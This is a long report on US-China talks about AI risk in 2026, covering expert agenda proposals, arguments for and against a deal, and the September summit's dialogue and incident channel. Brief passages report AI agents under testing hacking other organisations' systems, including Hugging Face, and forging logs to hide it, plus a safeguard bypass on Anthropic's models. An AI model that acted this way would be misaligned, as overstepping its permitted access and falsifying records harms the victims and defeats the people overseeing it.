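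Bessent attributed China's interest to the American lead in general, while she attributed it to a specific danger that the lead created for China. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different agendas for the talks. If Beijing is mainly afraid of American models, it will want assurances about how the United States uses them, which a protocol against terrorists and criminals would not provide.

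Harding called the summit a "maintenance check" on the relationship. His June 3 list of its outcomes omits the AI dialogue, which Beijing had confirmed two weeks earlier. He drew the list from the White House fact sheet and Wang's briefing, neither of which mentioned the dialogue. Liu, who also worked mainly from official summaries, placed AI among the hard questions that the new trade board seemed designed to leave "outside the room". She was right about the board, but the two governments had agreed to discuss AI elsewhere.

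Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, supported a dialogue on frontier AI and wanted it to go further than Bessent had proposed. He suggested that Washington at least consider letting China benefit from the defensive use of models such as Mythos, since excluding such a large country would weaken shared efforts to protect critical infrastructure. The alarm over the request in Singapore suggests that this idea would have met strong opposition in Washington. The summit as a whole disappointed Triolo because the presidents had not clearly renewed the Busan truce on export controls and rare earths.

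The specialists at Fudan University were the most hopeful, though they acknowledged a gap between the results and expectations. They valued the reopening of a channel more than any immediate agreement. They also noted that Bessent's focus on non-state actors let both governments discuss a threat without addressing their own military competition or spying. They were less pleased with his promise to spread American values, which they read as an attempt to write the world's AI rules.

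They went too far in writing that the United States had for the first time publicly acknowledged China as an equal competitor. In the interview they were discussing, Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us". They had better grounds for questioning the size of the American lead. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. After Mythos, however, some American officials and people in the industry thought the lead had grown from about six months to nine months or even a year, according to Highload. These estimates measure different things, and users' preferences in ordinary conversations are a poor guide to how well a model can hack.

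Trump had told reporters that he expected Xi in Washington in late September. That gave officials about four months to decide who would attend the AI talks and what they would discuss.

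## What experts proposed for the talks in summer 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold official talks on AI, but neither government published an agenda. Experts in both countries spent the summer proposing their own. Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* in early September that Beijing had still not said publicly what it wanted, so many of the suggested topics came from the United States. Most experts wanted a modest exchange about a few risks, while some wanted the two countries to limit how fast anyone builds frontier models. Sceptics thought Washington could hold talks but should not sign any agreement.

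### Kimmel's poll

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled 13 people to find out which topics had a chance of surviving the tension between the two countries, and published the results in September. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six were involved in Track Two work on AI safety.

Each person rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on a topic, given the many ways US-China dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

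Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed to a sentence. The other was using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software, the freely shared code that much other software depends on. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help with the second topic, but that the work itself would require close cooperation. The Track Two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

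When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

The first three overlap, since a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen would fall under all of them. Kimmel recommended starting there, with a working group that first shares information, which requires little of either government, and later moves on to technical and political cooperation. He argued that specialists can discuss these threats in technical terms and that the two governments' interests generally align.

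The former officials, who had negotiated with China, were less hopeful about that plan than the combined ranking suggests. They thought the first three topics were worth discussing but doubted that official talks would get far, and they gave none of the three more than a 50 percent chance. Those topics therefore ranked high either because they scored well for value or because the other group was more optimistic.

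The poll is too small to establish much about the exact order of the topics. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average for that topic would have risen by almost 0.3 points, which could easily have moved it across the 50 percent line. The difference between the groups is more believable because it appeared on nearly every topic, although in a group of six, one or two unusually hopeful people could produce much of it. Kimmel also chose the participants from his own contacts and, for the Track Two group, from referrals. The poll is best treated as the opinion of a few experienced people, not as evidence of what Chinese officials would accept.

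Kimmel took some of his topics from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), which compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. The researchers found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. The former officials' low scores suggest another limit to this method, because two governments can describe a danger in similar words and still fail to act on it together.

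### An exchange of methods

Two American technology policy specialists, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), made the most modest proposal. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposed regular meetings at which technical experts from government agencies would share information and research, without the two sides trading concessions. The experts would start with three risks: AI-aided hacking, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. They would compare how they test models for these dangers before release and keep models under control afterwards.

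MacCarthy and Schonander wanted senior officials at the talks as well, because China might send a political figure. According to a rumour that summer, Beijing was considering sending Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership. MacCarthy and Schonander excluded from the talks export controls, Chinese access to American models such as Mythos, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models. Experts could discuss how to make open-weight models safer, but Beijing would see a demand to restrict them as an attack on its industry.

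MacCarthy and Schonander thought two other American proposals went too far. Chris McGuire wanted the dialogue to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo wanted a crisis mechanism with red lines on hacking, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until a long exchange had restored some trust.

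Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this kind of approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its AI systems for the sake of its own security, whatever the other country does. Talks would help each side do this better and show it what the other was doing. Without that information, he argues, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is sacrificing safety to win the race.

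As a rule of thumb for deciding what to share, Sheehan suggests that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, so officials would have to judge each technique separately. Sheehan also thinks Americans could learn from how China registers and tests models before release, without copying its censorship.

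An exchange could fill gaps in public knowledge. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites Concordia AI figures showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year. American officials would have to ask to learn how the other five test their models.

The design cannot restrain a government that expects to gain from taking a risk. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the nuclear pledge as a model, because each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. But if each country acts for its own reasons, either could drop a safety practice that no longer suited its interests. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and that governments might then have to adapt quickly.

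### Finding the right officials

Even a modest exchange requires officials who understand the tests and have the authority to discuss them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has brought that knowledge and authority together, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap".

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, has the most experience testing frontier models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. It was also in political trouble. In April the White House pushed out its new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The National Security Agency has more power and considerable expertise, but sending an intelligence agency to an early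 round would be awkward. Treasury Secretary Bessent had the president's confidence but only a small staff working on AI.

China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, armed forces, and industry, science and security ministries each deal with part of AI risk, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

Asia Society expected a layered arrangement to develop over at least one or two years. Technical bodies would compare tests, while diplomats and security officials supervised those bodies and negotiated narrow confidence-building measures. It suggested weapons of mass destruction might be the easiest early subject, because neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire them. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency could supply the expertise, as it has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024.

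Secrecy would limit what these experts could say. An executive order from June 2026 asks American companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can test how well the models can hack. The tests are classified, so American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that they test for hacking, but perhaps not how, even though hacking is the first risk on MacCarthy and Schonander's list. They could say more about the nuclear work, because Anthropic and the government developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other companies.

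Kimmel suggested that Washington could seek public comments before the talks began, as it had for the trade board agreed in May, by asking laboratories, universities and safety organisations which AI risks require the other government's cooperation. *AI Dialogue with China*, published just before the May summit by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, objected to Treasury's role altogether. It warned that finance officials would look for commitments and measurable results to announce, as they do in trade negotiations.

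### The Tsinghua programmes

Xiao based her agenda on the International AI Safety Report, which divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society. On misuse, she proposed that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also make their labels for AI-generated content compatible and cooperate against fraud. On malfunctions, a joint technical working group would meet regularly to discuss testing and incident reporting. On effects on society, her agenda covers child protection, jobs and education, which she considers the least politically sensitive subjects.

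Xiao presents the first part of her proposal as a way to stop non-state actors, but some of it would limit governments too. A list of unacceptable cyber activities would mean little unless it applied to the American and Chinese intelligence services. This makes her proposal more useful than cooperation against terrorists alone, and probably harder to agree on.

Sun Chenghao's programme, in the June report by Xiao and colleagues, is much broader. Besides talks on loss of control and biosecurity, he proposes that the two countries discuss how AI is changing work and use it together in climate forecasting, disaster relief and public health. He wants them to build on the existing nuclear principle and not rush into detailed military talks. Both governments could accept many of these projects fairly easily. But if officials spend their first meetings on the easier projects, they may never reach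 the risks that led them to meet.

Xiao wants the talks to include both technical officials and independent scientists, who would meet online or in third countries without fearing for their careers or future visas. Sun gives think tanks, scholars and retired officers a supporting role. Chinese companies also wanted to take part. In May, a researcher from Alibaba joined Xiao and two other Chinese scholars on CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), where they discussed what companies' direct experience could add to Track Two.

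Neither author proposes a cap on computing power or a pause in training. Xiao does not ask Washington to trade chips for safety promises either, but she wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. American sceptics would object to this because it could delay measures against China whenever talks were expected.

### Deals on training and computing power

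In the same months, some Americans argued that comparing tests would be too slow. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under internal testing had hacked other organisations' systems. One of them, an OpenAI agent, got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Xiao, a Chinese open-source model helped contain it. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI.

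Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted officials to take up that request in September. They would start with an American technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and answer Chinese questions. Then the Americans would ask directly whether China was open to slowing development when a serious danger appeared. The think tank proposed five results:

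- an emergency line between the governments
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group with a date for its first meeting
- a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The post had set two conditions for talks: Washington must distinguish such threats from technological competition and show that any rules bind American companies too. The center thought the second condition was nearly met, since the US government had already restricted the release of some American models. The center would include officials, scientists, companies and non-profits in the working group and keep arguments about chips and distillation out of it. It did not specify what a slowdown would involve or how either side would check it.

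Bessent rejected a pause on September 8, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The center saw this as an opportunity, because his objection would no longer hold if China agreed to pause. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) explains that China probably would not agree because its companies have less computing power and believe that AI that rapidly improves itself is still far away. They are trying to catch up and see no crisis that would justify slowing down.

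The most ambitious proposal was Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published as a recommendation in *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how each country would check on the other. Both would put their chips in known data centres, where auditors could see what the chips were doing, and auditors at the chip factories would make sure that new chips went to those data centres. The United States could then be confident that it could watch at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, and China would have similar knowledge of American chips.

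Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, described further terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, while those serving customers would stay private. If the deal collapsed, each country could also destroy the other's new computing power, either through remote switches or because the rival had built it in a third country. In his example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so each could destroy the other's data centres without bloodshed or a world war.

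Plan A covers verification more fully than any other proposal from that summer, but people who share its concerns have found serious gaps. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan describes monitoring in detail but gives no procedure for the two governments to make decisions. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the countries would keep accumulating chips while they paused software research. If the deal then broke down, AI could improve much faster than if they had never paused.

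Kimmel called Plan A "wide-eyed". The plan depends on the kind of inspections that China has been reluctant to accept even in traditional arms control, and no government had proposed anything like it.

### The case against a deal

Kimmel, who disagrees with the sceptics' conclusion, reports their argument that long negotiations delay any change to the status quo and that Beijing almost certainly wants this delay in some fields. Each government might also hold talks only to have something to announce or to look responsible. Meanwhile, Chinese companies would continue to catch up.

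McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, made the strongest version of this case for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit. He argues that China fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with AI, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get American technology, as he thinks it did in Geneva. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and some believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing before that crisis, but nine months after it they signed their first agreements on a hotline and nuclear testing.

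A second objection is that countries could cheat. R Street Institute gives two historical warnings. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan left the system in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. AI would be harder to police, because inspectors cannot measure a model as they can a ship, and research that breaks an agreement looks the same as research that complies with it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify," as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

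Ambiguous terms can cause problems even if neither side cheats. "Loss of control" is as ambiguous as "controllable", and the Center for American Progress cites the researcher Zilan Qian's finding that Chinese writers use it in many senses. According to Chan, Chinese officials worry most about fake videos of leaders, forbidden political statements, emotional dependence on chatbots and social unrest. Both governments could therefore sincerely promise to control dangerous AI, and China could keep the promise by tightening censorship.

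The sceptics' best precedent is the 2015 promise by Obama and Xi on commercial hacking. It covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", not ordinary espionage. To prove a violation, the victim had to show who broke in, that the other government knew about it, and that the purpose was commercial. Kimmel says neither country trusted the other to judge intent.

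A promise about AI could fail in the same way. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation was standard industry practice, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The two governments again disagreed about what Beijing knew and whether the conduct was wrong. Xiao's voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities would face the same problem, because a victim would still have to prove who was responsible.

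Some Chinese sceptics quoted by Geopolitechs believe that Washington asks for guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when the lead is large. Others ask why the United States, if it is so worried about frontier AI, does not regulate its own companies first.

### What supporters answered

Supporters conceded much of this. Sheehan agrees that trust is unrealistic, but says the talks do not need it. He argues that Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who claim to take a risk seriously, but that a few hours of technical questions will often reveal whether those officials have thought about it. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, argued at an Asia Society event in July that talks show Washington where China is going with AI, including weaknesses that the US might exploit (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US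 security interests*). Her argument may persuade hawks in Washington, but it would hardly encourage Chinese officials to speak openly.

The objection about cheating is strongest against agreements that limit what a country may build. If the two sides only compare tests, China can take American ideas and offer none, but the United States loses only what it chose to share. Sheehan's rule is meant to keep that loss small. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks distrust need not rule out an agreement with limits either, if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But each side would still need to verify that the other was constrained, which Sacks considers impossible.

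Supporters of the talks say Beijing would gain little from stalling if Washington decided on chips and sanctions as though no talks were taking place. Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic talks, and Sheehan would walk out if China wanted only to bargain over chips. This approach fails if American officials postpone sanctions to protect a meeting, which makes Xiao's request for restraint before each round more important than it first appears.

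Most of the sceptics were open to some form of talks. R Street wanted the two countries to identify shared concerns and set up crisis channels. McGuire accepted a dialogue limited to safety, alongside tighter export controls. Some politicians were more sceptical, such as Senator Richard Blumenthal, who told Semafor that talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

McGuire estimated the American lead at eight months and thought stricter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He expected that a frightened Beijing would then accept limits and keep to them. This is the weakest part of his case, since his own evidence from arms control shows China racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind. A wider gap in AI could likewise lead China to race, especially if Chinese officials expect a dominant United States to stop negotiating.

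Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University also doubted that the September summit would produce the joint working group that American officials wanted. He told The Economist that real cooperation "might also need some accident or crisis". McGuire had considered waiting for such a shock but rejected the idea as a gamble on disaster.

### The unofficial meetings

Experts from the two countries discussed many of these questions in private that summer. Samm Sacks told KPBS that the Track Two meetings she attended in Shanghai and Beijing were "very substantive". She heard a shared sense of vulnerability and much common ground, despite the disputes over chips and distillation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' economics dialogue also covered AI. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in it, said that such talks help each side understand the other's red lines and likely reactions.

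The meetings were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the participants agreed on anything specific. Sacks's impression fits Shanahan's report that Chinese participants had become more willing to discuss AI, but both were describing people who had chosen to attend.

The Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on August 25 was more public and more general. It was the third in a series that the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society began in 2023, and the first since June 2024. Its theme was "constructive strategic stability", the phrase from the May summit. According to Global Times, the participants discussed political trust, trade, and cooperation in AI, science and technology. Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, listed fields for closer cooperation, including health, farming, tourism and law enforcement, but not AI. No proposal on AI from the dialogue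 became public.

Wang Huning, China's top political adviser, met the American participants the day before. According to the Chinese account, the Americans told him that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI.

Some Track Two participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged than its predecessors, which made their work harder. NPR did not name them or the officials who had stopped listening. The White House had agreed to official AI talks, but participants were less sure than they had been under Biden that anyone preparing for the talks would use their work.

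Sacks thought the two governments could help most by saying at a high level that they needed to address AI safety together, which would make it easier for experts to continue. Sarah Beran, a former Biden official about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, was planning the committee's next Track Two meeting for the autumn. She hoped to start from whatever Trump and Xi said together in Washington.

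## The New York talks and the Washington summit of September 2026

In May Bessent expected the AI talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started about four months later. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on September 20, 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met at the White House. By the end of that week both governments had announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel.

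### Planning the first round

Reuters reported on July 21 that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit. Four of its five anonymous sources said Bessent would lead the US side. The governments had not yet settled the agenda, the location or the other participants, according to The Straits Times' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*.

Analysts told Reuters that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. These were all questions about American policy, whereas Bessent had wanted to talk about terrorists and criminals. Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese models, while Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreigners' access to the strongest ones. Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle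 little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

By early September, Reuters had reported the outline of an American agenda, which The Indian Express carried in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. The United States wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. The Americans had a recent and embarrassing example of their own to discuss, since OpenAI and security researchers had just disclosed that nearly 700 rogue agents hacked Hugging Face in July and forged logs to hide it.

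Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans that the talks were important and saw them as a major result of the coming summit. China's internet regulator, which usually focuses on content, also warned publicly about "extreme AI loss of control risks".

Beijing kept AI and the trade negotiations together by sending a delegation led by He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart. Another possible leader was Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policies on technology, AI and semiconductors and had warned in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. A delegation under Ding would have separated AI from the trade negotiations.

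Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals, according to a single anonymous source cited by Reuters. Biden's officials had used Track Two in much the same way before the military talks resumed. If the account of Mundie's role is accurate, it complicates the complaint that the Trump administration was less engaged with unofficial dialogue. The administration may have relied on one trusted intermediary while paying little attention to other unofficial channels.

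### The June order on Anthropic's models

Three disputes took place during these preparations. On June 12, four weeks after the Beijing summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards that Fable 5 has for general use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company switched off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

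The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's use for finding software flaws. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a legal note, describes the order as the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

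The order extended the kind of control that Beijing already resented for chips to models, and it showed that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight. This probably helps explain why Beijing wanted to ask about future releases, even though the order did not single out China and Anthropic had already refused a Chinese request for access to Mythos that spring. On June 25, while the order was still in force, People's Daily Online (2026) complained that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry despite the presidents' agreement in May.

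### The distillation accusations

The dispute over distillation was more dangerous for the talks because it could lead to sanctions. That summer Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help build its K3 model. On September 8 the FBI and the National Security Agency extended the accusation to Chinese laboratories more generally. Beijing threatened to retaliate if Washington took action against Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times.

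He Lifeng still met Bessent 12 days after the agencies' accusation. Reuters' source had said Washington wanted to raise distillation at the meeting, but the reports from New York do not record whether it did.

### A slowdown that neither government wanted

The third dispute arose because American AI leaders asked for slower development. After the employees' letter in July, The Business Times reported that technology leaders had also called on developers to pace their work for safety.

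Trump asked the companies not to slow down, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the companies' calls as "fear-mongering". Beijing had its own reason to be wary, since a pause could preserve the American companies' lead.

This dispute did less damage to the talks than it might have, because both governments rejected the same proposal. Before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes the post. The Foreign Ministry's reply to the companies gives his claim some support. Both countries had also signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation, at a G20 innovation meeting shortly before the talks.

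### The meeting in New York

A White House official had told Reuters that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". The denial was accurate in a narrow sense, because the AI session took place on Sunday, September 20, as part of a round of trade talks rather than as the separate meeting that Reuters' sources had described.

Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke to reporters late that day at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a "US-China AI dialogue", which he wanted to produce "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". He also said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), he argued that the two leading AI powers needed to move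 "from opaque to more transparency".

The notification mechanism was only an American proposal at this stage, and the Chinese account did not mention it. The state news agency Xinhua described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on trade and reported in a single sentence that the teams had also held dialogues on AI-related issues. China Daily nevertheless put AI in the headline of *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

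Beijing had wanted technical talks, and one of Reuters' sources had said in September that Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might attend. Published accounts of the New York talks name only trade and finance officials: Bessent, Greer, He Lifeng and Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Technical staff may also have attended, but nobody reported a discussion of testing methods or of what counts as a frontier model.

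Li said the talks had taken place in a good atmosphere and that a working group would continue them on Monday. Bessent had been less friendly in the days before, warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. In a statement to Axios, he had also said he was open to discussing shared risks and ways of "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He did not explain how Washington would avoid this split while restricting China's access to American chips and models.

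### Xi's state visit

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. Trump received him with military parades, a flyover and a state banquet attended by many technology executives. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance".

Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

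Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention AI in his long briefing after the May summit, but he did this time. He said the presidents had agreed to "make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms" and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Joint work against misuse is close to what Bessent had wanted in May. But neither government included it in its published terms for the dialogue, so it is safer to treat it as Wang's description of the conversation.

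### The two official texts

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday, September 25. About six hours later, Xinhua announced the same arrangements in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and it published the full list of eight outcomes that evening, Beijing time. AI is the seventh item on that list, after drug enforcement and before two pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

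The table compares the White House's wording, as The Korea Times quoted it, with the Chinese list, as Xinhua published it.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese outcome list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
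| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences are so similar, apart from the name of the technology, that officials must have negotiated them. This is clear progress since May, when the United States made its announcement in interviews and China made its own in an answer at a press conference.

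The remaining differences are small. According to the White House, the dialogue already existed, while the Chinese wording could mean that the two sides still had to set it up. Both texts describe the incident channel as not yet established. Unlike "in November", "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies they counted the New York talks as the first.

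Neither text identifies who would take part in that exchange. The Korea Times thought the White House was referring to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, where China would host the Asia-Pacific summit in November. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, instead expected a dialogue specifically on AI that month.

The agreed purpose is weaker than what Bessent had asked for in New York. He wanted the two governments to agree on common goals and threats, but the texts commit them only to "exchange views" and list no shared dangers. His "notification mechanism" became a "communication channel" that is no longer limited to national security incidents. The new wording may give governments a way to report incidents without suggesting that they should. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear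 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Some news coverage also made the agreement sound firmer than it was. CBS News and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) both called the arrangement an "AI safety channel" in their headlines, but neither government used the word "safety" in its sentences about it.

### What Beijing accepted about "super intelligence"

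Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. He wanted American government documents to say "super intelligence" instead. Bessent still used the term "AI dialogue" on September 20, so the American name seems to have changed in the few days before the fact sheet appeared.

The White House claimed that Xi had also agreed to the new name. *США и Китай договорились создать канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ*, a Russian-language report from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, gives a fuller version of the claim, in which the agreed term applies to "the relevant new technologies". Trump made a much weaker claim, that Xi seemed to like the name.

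The Chinese Foreign Ministry said in a statement on the term, quoted by Mint, that Beijing "attaches importance to the US side's position" and respects its wording. It added that all parties could discuss the question in depth and "seek consensus" as the technology developed.

In this response, the ministry accepted that Washington may use its own term. It did not promise that Beijing would use it too, and its reference to seeking consensus implies that there was none yet. But the ministry did not deny that Xi had agreed. Publicly contradicting Trump at the end of a friendly visit would have been damaging, and the wording allowed Beijing to avoid doing so.

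NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a Reuters report, said that Beijing "valued" Washington's use of the new term. This made the statement sound warmer than the version Mint quoted, in which China attached importance to the American position but only respected the wording.

The disagreement need not affect the dialogue's scope, because both governments mean all AI. But anyone who reads the American term in its usual, narrower sense could conclude that the incident channel does not cover existing models.

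### What the agreement left out

Chips were the largest omission. The Chinese list does not include them, and The Korea Times and ABC News, in detailed reports on the White House fact sheet, mention rare earths, coal and tariffs but no chip agreement. Greer had said in New York that export controls were not on the agenda for the two sides' AI discussions.

This was a change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegation had pressed the subject. Beijing may have accepted the change because Bessent and He also ran the trade talks, where they could discuss chip export controls on the same day. Greer's remark does not rule this out.

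The wider bargain probably covered one export control. The presidents extended the trade truce for two months beyond November 10, and the original truce had suspended the American rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. If the extension covers all the terms of that truce, the rule stays suspended, and China could lose that technology concession if relations broke down again, even though the AI item did not mention the rule.

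The Chinese list of outcomes also omits access to Mythos, the release of future American models and restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, all of which Beijing had reportedly wanted to discuss. It does not include the American idea that laboratories should police themselves, or any agreement on distillation. The two governments could still discuss these subjects under a purpose as broad as "risks and benefits", but they had not promised to.

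The Chinese list included a promise of a separate memorandum, "as soon as possible", on crisis communication between the two armed forces, but did not connect it with AI. Xi's general remark about human control added nothing to what he and Biden had agreed on nuclear weapons.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Samm Sacks had argued before the summit that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI incidents would be an important start, even if the talks achieved little else.

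The White House was already setting limits. Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it could not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This position restricts what Beijing could build on the bilateral talks, because China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

Trump went further on Saturday, September 26, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He estimated its lead over China at a year or more, perhaps two, without explaining how he measured it. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. An incident channel can work under that policy, but the comparison of testing methods that many experts had proposed would require American officials to share at least some information with China.

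## How an AI incident channel would work

The September agreement covers the incident channel in one sentence. As Stan noted, the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Neither government's text names the offices that would send and receive messages. Officials have to settle such details before either government can use the channel to send a useful warning.

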